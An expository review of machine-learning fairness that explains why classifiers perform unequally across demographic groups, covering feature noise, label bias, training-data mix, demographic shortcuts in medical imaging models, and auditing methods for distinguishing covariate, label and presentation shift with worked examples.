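Noisy features can create a gap even when both groups are measured equally carefully. Khani and Liang (2019), in *Feature Noise Induces Loss Discrepancy Across Groups*, prove this for linear regression, which predicts a number instead of a category. Suppose a regression estimates students' knowledge from a test whose errors have the same distribution for everyone. In a numerical example from the paper, true knowledge averages 1 in one group and 4 in another group half its size. Because the test is noisy, the regression pulls its estimates towards the overall average of 2, so it overestimates the first group by 0.27 on average and underestimates the second by 0.55, even with unlimited data.

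Adding group membership to the model removes the average error in each group. But two students from different groups with the same knowledge and test score then get estimates 1.8 points apart. More data would not solve the problem. Khani and Liang suggest measuring the same feature repeatedly, which makes it possible to estimate the noise and correct for it.

They also added artificial noise to real data. The noise widened the gap in squared error between racial groups in data on crime in US communities, where the groups' features differed greatly, but not between male and female law students, whose features had similar distributions. A gap alone is therefore poor evidence that an institution measured one group badly.

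The same noise can also change the difference in separability. Nichani, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Privacy Always Harm Fairness?*, study noise that organisations add to data on purpose to protect privacy. They define the Chernoff Difference as the gap between two groups' Chernoff information. If a group's class means are m apart, its variance within each class is σ² and the added noise has variance η², its Chernoff information under normal distributions is

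C = m² / [8(σ² + η²)]

Noise removes a larger share of the information from a group whose variance was already small. In one of the paper's examples, noise with a variance of 1 increases the Chernoff Difference from 1.3 to 3.9. In another, noise with a variance of about 2 reduces it from 11.1 to zero. There, the more separable group's Chernoff information falls from 11.5 to 0.34, and the other group's falls from 0.42 to 0.34. Both groups become less separable, so equal separability does not justify every loss of information.

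Theorem 1 shows that a trade-off exists but not how steep it is. Nichani and colleagues plotted fairness-accuracy curves, which show how much accuracy a classifier loses as the gap in miss rates narrows. The curves were steeper when the Chernoff Difference was larger, in simulations and in a task with handwritten digits. The team also built a neural network that estimates Chernoff information from samples. With 10,000 samples per class, the network was accurate for up to about 20 features but clearly overestimated Chernoff information beyond 30, so they had to compress the digit images before using it.

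On six numerical features from the census income data, the Chernoff Difference between men and women was small and the curves were nearly flat. This result need not contradict Chen and colleagues' estimate of higher noise for men, because the Chernoff Difference leaves out prevalence and the two teams used different features.

### Biological differences

Some features are less informative in one group for biological reasons. Petersen, Holm and colleagues (2023), in *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning*, note that breast tissue hides part of the chest on an X-ray and that ultrasound images of obese patients tend to be poorer. *Open Challenges on Fairness of Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging Applications* (2024) adds that differences in breast density may make cancer harder to diagnose in some groups of women. In these cases the relation between features and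 outcome is noisier in one group, but past discrimination is not the cause.

In other cases, the trait that doctors measure may predict the outcome less well in one group. Older patients more often have several illnesses at once, so even a perfect image of one organ could leave more doubt about what will happen to them. The assumption of equal separability in the true traits is then false, unless those traits include everything that affects the outcome. If they do, both groups are perfectly separable and the assumption is trivially true, but it no longer helps to decide what a hospital should have measured.

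A gap with a biological cause need not be permanent. Petersen and colleagues note that fluctuating hormone levels can make some diagnoses harder in women, at least when measurements of those levels are unavailable. A hospital could order the measurements, and if it fails to do so without good reason, it bears some responsibility for the gap, even though it did not cause the fluctuations. A social cause may explain only part of a gap. After accounting for thin files and other differences in credit records, Blattner and Nelson attribute the remainder partly to how lenders report defaults and partly to differences in how predictable default is.

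## The view that gaps are made in training

Even when the features are equally informative in two groups, training can produce a classifier that works better in one of them. *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019) gives the example of two engineers. One finds that a smile detector misses more smiles among women, and it improves on women after she collects more images of them. The other finds that a hiring model rarely recommends women, but collecting more data on women changes nothing because the model learns from human ratings of candidates instead of their actual qualifications. Both gaps come from how people built the models, but they need different fixes.

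### A threshold fitted to the majority

Suppose a classifier diagnoses a disease from a single test score. In group A, healthy people's scores follow N(0, 1) and sick people's follow N(2, 1). In group B, both distributions are one unit higher. Half of each group is sick, so the only difference between the groups is a presentation shift. The AUC is 0.92 in both groups, and each group's best threshold (1 for A, 2 for B) gives an accuracy of 84.1%.

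A group-blind classifier has to use one threshold for everyone. If a share w of the training data comes from group A, the most accurate threshold is the one that maximises

w × accuracy in A + (1 − w) × accuracy in B

| Group A's share of the data | Best shared threshold | Accuracy, A | Accuracy, B | False positive rate, A | False positive rate, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.5 | 81.2% | 81.2% | 6.7% | 30.9% |
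| 90% | 1.08 | 84.1% | 75.2% | 14.1% | 46.9% |
| 100% | 1 | 84.1% | 73.9% | 15.9% | 50.0% |

With an even mix of training data, both groups lose about three points of accuracy compared with their own best thresholds. With a 90/10 mix, group A loses almost nothing and group B loses nine points. A shared threshold reduces accuracy because of the class-conditional difference, and the mix of the training data determines how the loss is divided between the groups.

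The calculation uses the exact distributions, so the gap does not come from having too few examples of group B, and more data with the same mix would give the same threshold. In a population that is 90% group A, 1.08 is also the threshold of the best possible group-blind predictor, so Pfohl and colleagues would expect this gap. The gap is still avoidable, because a group-aware model could use a separate threshold for each group and reach 84.1% in both.

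With more features, a pattern that holds in the majority can be reversed in a minority. *How big data is unfair* describes a hypothetical social network that tries to detect fake user names. Among white Americans, a very rare name is typically a sign of a fake, but in some ethnic groups real names are far more diverse. A standard algorithm trained on everyone would roughly learn the majority's rule. If it were right about every majority name and wrong about half the names in a minority that makes up a tenth of users, its overall error rate would be only 5%. The essay adds that even if a simple linear rule works within each group, learning a combination of two such rules is a much harder computational problem.

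### When a group's share of the data matters

Engineers often respond to a gap by balancing the groups in the training data. Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, show that this can make a large difference only if people with the same outcome look different to the model depending on their group. Let Z be the model's internal representation of a case, and let ε be the total variation distance between the groups' distributions of Z given the outcome. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event. If two classifiers use the same Z but different mixes of training data, and the groups have the same prevalence, then

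|change in a group's accuracy| ≤ 2ε + |change in overall accuracy|

When ε is near zero, changing the mix can hardly affect one group without affecting every group, but the bound rules out little when ε is large. In the threshold example, ε is 0.38, so the bound allows group B's accuracy to change by more than 75 points, but moving from an even mix to a 90/10 mix changes it by only 6 points.

Alloula and colleagues tested the idea on digits, chest X-rays, skin images and online comments. They retrained the last layer of each model on eleven datasets of equal size, in which a group's share rose from 0% to 100%. The chest X-ray model was equally accurate for older patients whether all of the retraining images came from older patients or none did. A skin model was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source when the retraining data included none of them. The effect of a group's share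 was larger where the groups' representations were further apart. It did not consistently depend on whether the group had been rare in the original training data, or on how badly the model had performed on it.

In two large radiology models, balancing the data by imaging procedure or X-ray angle raised accuracy by two to three percentage points, while balancing by sex or race had little effect. The theorem also fits Pombal and colleagues' finding that unequal group sizes caused no unfairness on average, because they assigned people to groups at random.

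A classifier can still perform worse on a group simply because it was trained on too few examples from that group, which accounted for part of the gap between men and women in Chen and colleagues' census data. But adding data is not a reliable fix. *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness* (2026), a study of intensive care records, started with 1,000 cases and added patients from one subgroup at a time. For nearly all combinations of subgroup and hospital, adding more patients did not consistently bring larger gains, even when the added patients came from the same source.

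### Labels that miss cases in one group

Undertesting, which Chang and colleagues simulated, leaves some of a group's sick patients recorded as healthy. How much this harms the group depends on whether the model can tell who belongs to it. Jones and Glocker explain this by writing a group-blind prediction as an average over groups:

P(Y = 1 | X) = Σₐ P(Y = 1 | X, A = a) P(A = a | X)

The last factor is the probability that a patient with image X belongs to group a. Suppose patients with a certain image have a 60% risk of disease in each of two equal-sized groups, but a quarter of one group's positives are labelled negative, so its recorded risk is 45%. If the model can infer the group from the image, a well-trained model returns 45% for the mislabelled group and 60% for the other, and a threshold of 50% misses the mislabelled group's patients. If it can't, it returns the average of the two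 recorded risks, 52.5%, for everyone. This is below the true risk but above the threshold, so the model marks them all positive.

Jones and Glocker tested this by mislabelling a quarter of one group's positives in eleven combinations of medical image dataset and demographic attribute, then measuring accuracy on correctly labelled images. Accuracy did not fall significantly where a classifier's AUC for recognising the group was below 0.9. Above 0.9, the loss grew and mainly affected the mislabelled group.

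The labels used to choose the threshold also matter. In *Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability*, Stanley, Mehta and colleagues (2025) trained models to recognise dense breast tissue in about 192,000 mammograms. The groups were three makes of scanner, which a model could tell apart perfectly. For one make at a time, they relabelled 30% of the patients in the second-densest category as not dense. They chose a single threshold that gave an overall false positive rate of 10% on a separate validation set.

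Mislabelling images from Fujifilm scanners, which made up 2.7% of the data, reduced the true positive rate for those images from 92% to 75%. The rates for the other makes barely changed. Training had lowered the scores of dense Fujifilm images, but the threshold did not fall with them because it depended mostly on images from the other makes.

The effect of mislabelling images from Hologic scanners, which made up 89% of the data, depended on the validation labels. With correct validation labels, the threshold adjusted and the true positive rate for Hologic images was still 90%. When the validation labels had the same errors, the rate was 52%, because many dense images that the model identified as dense counted as false positives, and keeping the apparent false positive rate at 10% required a much higher threshold.

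### Missing people, wrong labels and proxies

Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, compared several of these flaws on five tabular and two medical imaging datasets. They altered the training data but not the test data. To simulate underrepresentation, they removed 20%, 80% or all of the disadvantaged group. To simulate label bias, they changed the same shares of that group's positive labels to negative. Proxies are features that reveal group membership, and they measured proxy strength by how well a classifier could predict the group from the other features. The models did not take group membership as an input.

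The table shows the advantaged group's true positive rate minus the disadvantaged group's, in percentage points. "Positive" means the favourable outcome in the tabular data, such as a high income or not reoffending, and the presence of a condition in the medical images.

| Data and attribute | AUC for predicting the group | Undamaged data | Whole group removed | 20% of positives mislabelled | All positives mislabelled |
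|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, sex | 1.00 | 1 | 6 | 9 | 48 |
| Census income, marital status | 0.99 | 36 | 29 | 43 | 63 |
| Community crime, race | 0.98 | 33 | 28 | 39 | 67 |
| Census income, sex | 0.93 | 8 | 21 | 21 | 55 |
| Skin images, skin type | 0.89 | 9 | 11 | 16 | 28 |
| German credit, age | 0.79 | 7 | 6 | 10 | 25 |
| COMPAS, race | 0.69 | 17 | 16 | 21 | 15 |
| Employment, race | 0.68 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 9 |

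Removing a whole group significantly widened the gap in only two of the eight cases. Mislabelling was much more harmful where the other features were strong proxies for the group. In the income data, mislabelling a fifth of high-earning women had the same effect as removing every woman. Where proxies were weak, as in the employment data, wrong labels lowered the true positive rate in both groups, so the gap stayed small. Removing the strongest proxies also weakened the effect of the wrong labels.

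A gap in true positive rates is not always a good measure of the harm from underrepresentation. In the threshold example, cutting group B's share from 50% to 10% narrows that gap from 24 points to 15, even though B's accuracy falls. But Ceccon and colleagues found the same broad pattern in balanced accuracy, the average of the true positive and true negative rates, which would reflect B's loss. They warn against using their result as an excuse to leave people out. Where good data on a disadvantaged group are scarce, they recommend saving those data for testing.

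They also propose three measures for detecting the flaws in a dataset. For underrepresentation, they subtract the disadvantaged group's share of the data from the advantaged group's. For proxies, they use the AUC for predicting the group. For label bias, they train a classifier and calculate the Separation Difference. With a for the advantaged group and d for the disadvantaged one, it is

SD = ½ [xAUC(a, d) − xAUC(d, a)] + ½ [AUC(a) − AUC(d)]

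Adding one flaw at a time raised the matching measure and left the others fairly flat on nearly all the datasets. On COMPAS, though, adding wrong labels hardly changed the Separation Difference.

A high Separation Difference (SD) does not prove that labels are wrong. If group B is the advantaged group in the threshold example, SD is ½ (0.983 − 0.760) = 0.11, although every label is correct. SD can also miss a class-conditional difference. Rearranging the formula shows that it compares how well each group's positives rank against an equal mix of both groups' negatives. In Dutta and colleagues' exam example, the positives have the same scores in both groups, so SD is zero despite the gap in AUC. Ceccon and colleagues acknowledge that it may be impossible to distinguish flawed data from accurate data on groups that really differ.

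### Models that encode age, sex and race

Strong proxies are common in medical images, and a model may use them as a shortcut. If older patients in the training data are ill more often, signs of age can raise the predicted risk for a healthy older patient and lower it for a sick younger one. In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) looked for such shortcuts in six chest X-ray datasets from the United States, Spain and Vietnam, one dataset of skin images and one of retinal photographs. They trained 3,456 models on the largest dataset, MIMIC-CXR, which has 357,167 X-rays from Boston. The models predicted an enlarged heart, fluid around the lungs, a collapsed lung or "no finding".

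To measure encoding, the team froze the features a model had learned for diagnosis and trained a simple classifier to predict age, sex or race from them. A higher AUC meant that the features contained more demographic information. The fairness gap was the difference between two groups in the share of sick patients the model missed, which for "no finding" meant ill patients it called healthy. Gaps between patients aged 18–40 and those aged 80–100 reached 30 percentage points.

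Models that encoded more demographic information had larger gaps. For "no finding", the correlation was 0.82 for age and 0.81 for sex and race combined, compared with 0.71 for race in detecting fluid and 0.59 for sex in detecting a collapsed lung. Yang and colleagues also equalised prevalence and the demographic mix in the test data. This reduced some of the gaps, but significant ones remained, so differences in prevalence could not fully explain them.

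Training methods that remove group information or give more weight to the worst-served group could nearly close the gaps on new patients from the same source, with little loss of overall AUC. For "no finding", however, models with smaller gaps in error rates had larger gaps in calibration.

The improvement often failed to carry over to other hospitals. Models with a higher AUC in Boston also had a higher AUC elsewhere, but a smaller fairness gap in Boston did not reliably mean a smaller one elsewhere. Of 16 combinations of diagnosis and attribute, five had a negative correlation between the gap in Boston and the gap elsewhere, and three had only a weak positive one. In another test, a model trained on Stanford X-rays had nearly equal error rates for men and women there, but in Boston it classified ill women as healthy 3.2 percentage points more often than ill men.

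Yang and colleagues then asked how a developer with data from only one hospital should choose a model. Across 42 combinations of outside dataset, diagnosis and attribute, choosing the model that encoded the least demographic information led to smaller gaps on average than choosing the model with the smallest gap on the original hospital's data. This is evidence for the training view, since models with similar overall accuracy can have very different gaps between groups in a new setting.

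### Encoding and use

As Yang and colleagues note, a correlation between how much group information a model encodes and how large its performance gaps are does not show that the model uses that information. A class-conditional difference could produce both. If a disease looks different in old and young patients, features that describe the disease in detail will also reveal age, and the same difference can make the disease harder to detect in one age group. The success of methods that remove group information doesn't show that the model used it either, because if a model's features held no group information among patients with the same outcome, error rates would be equal across groups whatever had caused the original gap.

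Testing whether a model uses demographic information requires removing that information and seeing whether the diagnosis changes. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) did this in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models* and found that sex, the most strongly encoded attribute, contributed almost nothing to the predictions.

Sharma (2026), in *Shortcut or Overlap?*, found more reliance on demographics. Removing the directions that represent age and sex from the features of six models, then retraining a simple disease classifier, lowered the AUC in all 12 combinations of model and diagnosis. This could also happen if the disease resembles ageing, because removing age would then remove signs of disease too. Sharma therefore repeated the test on pairs of sick and healthy patients of similar age, and of the same sex where there were enough pairs. In these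 pairs, age and sex no longer predicted the diagnosis, and removing them no longer lowered the AUC by more than 0.005, the smallest loss the test could reliably detect. The models had apparently used age and sex because they predicted disease in those datasets.

In one set of eye photographs, the healthy people were younger than the glaucoma patients because of how researchers assembled the data. Further training on these photographs left one model's AUC unchanged but nearly doubled how closely its glaucoma score tracked age among healthy eyes. Training can therefore strengthen a shortcut without changing overall performance. However, Sharma's erasure test measures how much the shortcut contributes to the overall AUC, not to the gap between groups.

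## Whether data can tell this difference from label shift and covariate shift

The three views suggest different responses to a performance gap: leaving the model alone, finding more informative features, or correcting the labels and the mix of training data. The right response depends partly on what differs between the groups. An auditor who knows each person's features, outcome and group can rule out some kinds of shift, but often can't tell what causes the remaining difference.

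### Comparing people with the same outcome

Under label shift, P(X | Y) is the same in both groups, so an auditor can test for it by comparing sick men with sick women and healthy men with healthy women. If there are only a few features, the auditor can compare them directly. An X-ray has too many pixels for that, so it is easier to compare scores from a group-blind model. If the model's AUC differs between the groups by more than chance would explain, the groups do not differ by label shift alone.

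Equal AUCs do not show that label shift is the explanation. In the example of the easier exam, one group's scores were a point higher, but the AUCs were equal. Comparing the groups' true and false positive rates at several thresholds would reveal that difference, but no comparison of scores can reveal a difference in features that the model ignores.

The test is less reliable for group-aware models, which can give sick women lower scores than sick men only because the disease is rarer among women. Under label shift, though, the best group-aware predictor differs between groups only by a constant added to everyone's log-odds to account for prevalence. This doesn't change anyone's rank within their group, so the AUCs should still be equal. With an imperfect group-aware model, the AUCs may differ because the model may have learned a worse rule for one group.

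The comparison also assumes that the labels are correct and that the dataset is representative of both groups. If a hospital recorded only severe cases in one group, the data would show a difference that does not exist in the population.

### Comparing people with the same features

Under covariate shift, two people with the same features have the same risk, whatever their groups. To test this, an auditor can train one model with group membership as an input and one without, then compare their predictions for new people. If group membership improves the predictions by more than chance would explain, P(Y | X) differs between the groups, which rules out covariate shift.

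The benefit of adding group membership depends on the measure. In simulations by Pfohl and colleagues, it generally improved the log loss, which penalises confident wrong predictions, whenever the group carried extra information. It did not reliably improve sensitivity and specificity, because a rise in one often came with a fall in the other.

A lack of improvement is weaker evidence, because the group may be too small for the model to learn how its risks differ, or the model may be too simple to use the information. Even if covariate shift holds, the groups can still have a class-conditional difference, as in the first example of mild and severe signs.

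### Matching the population to a group

Pfohl and colleagues combine these ideas in a weighted evaluation. They reweight the whole population until it resembles one group in some respect, then check whether the model performs the same on the reweighted population as on the group itself. The respect in which they match, V, can be the features, the outcome or the score. Each person i gets a weight equal to the probability that someone with the same V belongs to group a:

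wᵢ = P(A = a | Vᵢ)

T = (performance in group a) − (weighted performance in the whole population)

If T is zero, the difference in V can account for the gap between the group and the population. If T is clearly not zero, something else differs too.

In the example of mild and severe signs, each group has 100 people, and the classifier marks everyone with severe signs as positive. Of the 70 people with severe signs, 20 belong to group B, so each of the 70 gets a weight of 2/7. Of the 130 with mild signs, 80 belong to group B, so each of the 130 gets a weight of 8/13. With these weights, the 56 sick people with severe signs count as 16, and so do the 26 sick people with mild signs. The weighted true positive rate is therefore 16/32, or 50%, the same as in group B.

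The table also shows the calculation for two other ways the groups could differ. In the label shift row, severe signs appear in 80% of sick people and 20% of healthy people in both groups, but prevalence is 50% in group A and 20% in group B. In the presentation shift row, half of each group is sick, and severe signs appear in 50% of group B's sick people and about 6% of its healthy people.

| How the groups differ | True positive rate, group B | Population matched on signs | Population matched on disease |
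|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | 50% | 50% | 68% |
| Label shift | 80% | 73% | 80% |
| Presentation shift | 50% | 53% | 65% |

Matching on signs reproduces group B's rate only under covariate shift, and matching on disease does so only under label shift. Under presentation shift, neither reproduces it, but matching on signs comes within three points. With only 100 people in each group, chance could easily produce a difference of that size, so an auditor might wrongly conclude that the signs explain the gap.

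Matching on the score instead tests whether people with the same score have the same risk in every group, which is equal calibration.

The weights have the practical advantage of always lying between 0 and 1, whereas reweighting a group to resemble the population means dividing by P(A = a | V), which can give a few unusual people very large weights. But the auditor usually has to estimate P(A = a | V) with another model, and if that model is poor, the match will be poor too.

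### Simulations and census records

Pfohl and colleagues tried the method on simulated data with a single feature, training models on 50,000 people and testing them on another 20,000. For group-blind models, matching on the feature explained the gap under covariate shift and matching on the outcome explained it under label shift, but neither explained it under presentation shift. Matching on the score left no significant difference where the models were equally calibrated.

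The simulated differences were large. Under presentation shift, for example, positives averaged 1 and negatives −1 in one group, while positives averaged 0 and negatives 1 in the other. A high value therefore indicated disease in one group and health in the other. The simulation shows that the test works when the groups differ this much, but not how small a difference the test can detect.

The team then used Californian census records from 2013 to 2018 and divided people into six racial and ethnic groups. The ACSIncome task is to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year among about 950,000 people. The ACSPublicCoverage task is to predict who has public health insurance among about 730,000 people on low incomes. Prevalence ranged from 20% among Hispanic people to 50% among white people in the income task, and from 29% among Asian people to 51% among Black people in the insurance task.

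The evidence against covariate shift was stronger in the insurance task than in the income task. In the insurance task, group membership improved predictions for nearly every group, and matching on features generally left performance gaps unexplained. Group membership improved income predictions only slightly, and differences in features explained more of the gaps. Nobody knows the true causal structure of these records, so we cannot confirm from these results that the method identified the right kind of shift.

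A model's weaknesses can affect such tests, as the smallest group in the income data shows. This group, labelled "Other", combined American Indian, Alaska Native, Native Hawaiian and Pacific Islander people, and made up less than 1% of the sample. The group-blind model was calibrated differently for them than for others. Adding group membership as an input did not fix this, but training a separate model for each group did. Pfohl and colleagues suggest that the shared model may have fitted this group poorly because it had so few members.

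A badly fitted model can also pass the test. Suppose a classifier marks people with mild signs as positive and those with severe signs as negative. In the original covariate shift example, it finds 20% of sick people in group A and 50% in group B. Matching on signs still reproduces group B's 50% exactly, because the classifier treats everyone with the same signs alike. The match shows that the groups differ in their signs, but not that the classifier uses those signs sensibly.

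Matching on the score has a similar weakness, since the bank that judged applicants only by neighbourhood could pass that test too.

### Splitting a gap into parts

The matching method leaves part of the gap unexplained but does not divide the whole gap between causes. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) proposes a method that does. It was designed to compare training data with the data a model is later used on, but it also works for comparing two demographic groups.

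Let r_A(x) be the classifier's error rate among people in group A with features x, and r_B(x) the same for group B. These can be compared only for features that occur in both groups, so the method defines a shared mix of features, S. It gives the most weight to features that are common in both groups:

s(x) ∝ p_A(x) p_B(x) / [p_A(x) + p_B(x)]

Here p_A and p_B are the groups' feature distributions. If E means an average over a given mix of features, the gap splits into three parts:

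error in B − error in A = [E_S(r_A) − E_A(r_A)] + [E_S(r_B) − E_S(r_A)] + [E_B(r_B) − E_S(r_B)]

The outer brackets measure the effect of P(X), because only the mix of features changes in them, while the middle bracket changes only the error rates and so measures the effect of P(Y | X).

Cai and colleagues trained a model on people in West Virginia to predict who had a job. It was 70% accurate there but 61% accurate in Maryland, and the method attributed much of the drop to a difference in P(Y | X). The difference appeared because the researchers had deliberately left education out of the features, and people in Maryland tend to be better educated. When they trained a new model on West Virginians with education included, it was 70% accurate in Maryland. A difference in P(Y | X) can therefore mean that a useful feature is missing, even if the outcome arises in the same way in both places.

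*A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* also divides each part among individual features. In data from a San Francisco hospital, a model for predicting readmission was 70% accurate for patients in general but 53% accurate for patients with heart failure. The method attributed most of the drop to the difference in P(X), particularly in two diagnoses related to substance use. This matched what the hospital's doctors knew, since more than 80% of its heart failure patients reported current or past substance use.

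A second model, which predicted public health insurance, was 84% accurate in Nebraska and 66% in Louisiana. The method attributed most of the drop to a difference in P(Y | X), and income was the most important feature. The paper suggests a difference in the cost of living as a possible reason, but it also lists measurement error, different definitions of the outcome and missing features as general explanations for such a difference.

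An average performance gap can hide a larger one in part of the population. In *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025) therefore use a method called SHIFT to test whether any sufficiently large subgroup suffers an unacceptable drop in performance because of a change in either P(X) or P(Y | X). If one does, SHIFT looks for features that could explain the drop. In a separate comparison of Nebraska and Louisiana, SHIFT pointed to demographics instead of income. The explanation depends partly on which features a method considers. The earlier method could not have singled out age, sex or race, because it treated them as baseline variables and did not score their contribution.

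### Why the parts do not isolate the features given the outcome

These analyses split the data into P(X) and P(Y | X), but a class-conditional difference is a difference in P(X | Y), which can affect both parts. In the presentation shift example, the classifier's error rate is 20% in group A and about 28% in group B. The method of Cai and colleagues attributes 5.6 points of the difference to P(Y | X) and 2.4 points to P(X), although the groups differ only in how the disease shows in the signs.

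They point out that the same method works with other variables in place of X, including Y. With Y, it separates the effect of prevalence from the effect of P(X | Y). In the presentation shift example, the groups have equal prevalence, so the method correctly attributes all eight points to P(X | Y).

This version can also find a difference where there is no overall gap. In the original covariate shift example, accuracy was 80% in both groups. Splitting by Y shows that the difference in how the disease appears lowers group B's accuracy by 3.7 points, while the disease's lower prevalence there raises it by the same amount. Splitting by X gives zero for every part, because the error rate is 20% for both mild and severe signs in both groups.

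*A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* leaves a split of this kind to future work, along with gaps in AUC. Even a correct split by Y would show only how much P(X | Y) contributes to the gap, not whether biology, late diagnosis or a worse scanner made P(X | Y) differ between groups.

### When a group's prevalence changes

Comparing a group with itself over time can provide further evidence. Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, consider a disease that becomes more or less common within a group while P(X | Y, A) stays the same. They prove that the group's true and false positive rates do not change at any threshold. The ROC curve plots these rates against each other across all thresholds, so the group's curve and AUC do not change either. The result also covers group-aware scores if the model is unchanged.

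Other measures do change with prevalence. Suppose a classifier has a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 20%. If prevalence in a group falls from 50% to 20%, the share of the group marked positive falls from 50% to 32%, and the share of those marked positive who have the disease falls from 80% to 50%. In a simulation by Asiaee and Aryan, the gap in error rates between two groups stayed at about 0.03 as prevalence changed, while the gap in the share of people marked positive rose from almost zero to more than 0.2. The simulation held P(X | Y, A) fixed, so it confirms the mathematics but does not show how often real groups behave this way.

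A hospital could use the result to check whether prevalence explains a gap. If a disease becomes twice as common among women and their ROC curve stays the same, the model still tells sick women from healthy ones as well as it did before. If the curve moves, something besides prevalence has changed. For example, a screening campaign might find more cases and find them earlier, when the signs are milder.

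### Different causes that fit the same data

After an auditor rules out label shift and covariate shift, the difference between groups may still fit the definitions of both presentation shift and outcome shift. Suppose half the people in each of two groups have severe signs and the other half have mild signs. In group A, 80% of people with severe signs and 20% of people with mild signs have the disease. In group B, the figures are 60% and 40%. Both groups have the same P(X) and the same prevalence, 50%. But P(Y | X) and P(X | Y) both differ between the groups, so the example meets both definitions.

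The two cases differ only in the direction of causation. If the features are shadows on an X-ray, the disease causes them, and it shows less clearly in group B. If they are risk factors such as high blood pressure, they help to cause the disease, and something unrecorded must alter their effect in group B. The counts are identical in both cases, so the auditor has to know what the features are and when they were measured. Flores and colleagues associate causation from features to disease with predicting when a future event will happen, rather than diagnosing an existing condition.

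Knowing the direction does not identify the cause either. Jones and colleagues describe three kinds of disparity in medical images, each with a fair and an unfair example. Prevalence disparities are differences in how common the disease is in the data, presentation disparities in how it appears, and annotation disparities in how people or software label it.

| Disparity | Fair example | Unfair example |
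|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | Alzheimer's disease is more common in older people | Unequal access to skin clinics distorts how common a disease appears in each racial group |
| Presentation | Breast cancer looks different in men and women because of tissue density | Clinics in some places refer patients for ultrasound at a later stage of disease |
| Annotation | Doctors take age into account when diagnosing osteoporosis | Software labels reports less accurately in some languages |

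According to Jones and colleagues, the observed data alone cannot distinguish the fair example from the unfair one in any of these pairs. For example, suppose severe signs appear in 80% of group A's sick people, 50% of group B's sick people and 20% of healthy people in both groups. Dense tissue might hide the disease in some of group B, or doctors might refer group A later, when the disease is more advanced. Either could produce exactly these percentages, so every test based on them will give the same result in both cases.

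The appropriate response depends on what causes the difference. If the cause is biological, Jones and colleagues consider ordinary training appropriate, and including the patient's group as an input may help. If the cause is unequal referral, a model trained on these images may fail once referral becomes fair, and they know of no general remedy except better data. To judge roughly which pathways are unfair, they suggest asking whether the difference would still exist in an unbiased setting. Answering that requires medical and ethical knowledge that is not in the dataset.

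Jones and Glocker argue that opposing causal models can always fit the same data. Some assumptions can narrow the choice. Jones and colleagues accept that statistical tests may be enough in fields where only a few causal structures are plausible, but they doubt that medical imaging is such a field, because scanners, patients and diagnostic practices vary so much.

### Wrong labels

Every test so far uses the recorded outcome, so labels that are wrong more often in one group can make identical groups look different. Suppose half of each group is sick, and severe signs appear in 80% of sick people and 20% of healthy people in both groups. But in group B, a quarter of the sick people are recorded as healthy, regardless of their signs. The false positive rate in group B then appears to be 32% instead of 20%, and the AUC 0.74 instead of 0.80. The groups also appear to differ in prevalence, P(X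 | Y) and P(Y | X), although none of these differences is real.

Label errors can also hide a real difference. Suppose half of group B's sick people have mild signs, compared with a fifth of group A's, and doctors overlook three quarters of group B's mild cases and no other cases. Severe signs will then appear in 80% of the recorded cases in both groups. A classifier that marks only severe signs as positive will find 80% of the recorded cases in each group, but only 50% of the actual cases in group B. Undertesting could cause this pattern if doctors test mainly people with obvious signs.

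Collecting more records of the same kind would make the answer more precise but still wrong. Jones and colleagues note that performance figures are hard to interpret when annotation may differ between groups, because there is no reliable ground truth to measure performance against. They suggest relabelling the data under a single diagnostic policy.

### Groups that do not overlap

The test for covariate shift needs people from different groups who have similar features. If women's X-rays almost never resemble men's, nearly everyone whose X-ray matches the women's will be a woman. The auditor then compares women with women and finds no difference, whatever caused the performance gap.

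Pfohl and colleagues simulated groups with different P(Y | X). When they moved the groups' feature distributions so far apart that they hardly overlapped, matching on the feature explained the performance gap, as if the groups differed only by covariate shift. The group means were four standard deviations apart, so the feature identified the group with an AUC of 0.998.

Real chest X-rays come close to this, since Jones and Glocker could predict age, sex and race from them with AUCs above 0.9. These groups overlap more than those in the simulation, but an auditor who matches patients on everything in the image will still find few comparable patients in some parts of the data.

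An auditor could match on a smaller set of features, such as the size and position of a lesion, but the result depends on which features are chosen. Cai and colleagues showed this with a model that identifies land use from satellite images, comparing images taken before 2013 with images from 2016 onwards. With standard training, their analysis attributed most of the drop in accuracy to changes in the distribution of the model's internal features. They then trained the model to make those features similar in both periods. The model was no more accurate on the later images, but for the same images the analysis now attributed most of the drop to the relation between features and outcome.

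Comparing scores within each outcome does not require overlap, because both groups contain sick and healthy people. This often makes it the more usable test for medical images, but it cannot distinguish a difference in the disease from a difference in the surrounding anatomy.

### Data that would decide

A hospital can often learn more by investigating how its data were produced than by running another test on the same table. Singh and colleagues give the example of a readmission model trained at a university hospital and used at a hospital serving poorer patients. Accuracy fell by 6.1% on average, and by 15.4% in a subgroup of about two fifths of the second hospital's patients. SHIFT identified the number of emergency visits as an explanation for both the part of the drop due to P(X) and the part due to P(Y | X). The researchers checked the records and found that the two hospitals extracted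 this number differently. After they corrected it, the test no longer found a significant subgroup drop due to P(X).

For a gap between demographic groups in a diagnostic model, the useful data depend on which explanations are plausible.

| Possible cause | Data to collect | Evidence for this cause |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels | A reliable reference test for a random sample of each group, including people whom doctors would not normally test | The gap shrinks when the new results replace the old labels |
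| Late referral | Dates of first symptoms and referral, and the stage of disease at the scan | The gap shrinks among patients at the same stage |
| Tissue density | Density measurements, or a second type of scan that density affects less | The gap remains at the same stage but shrinks among patients with similar density |
| Different scanners | Scans of the same patients on both machines | A patient's score changes with the machine |
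| Poor fit to one group | More correctly labelled data from that group, for training and testing a separate model | The separate model has a clearly higher AUC on new patients |

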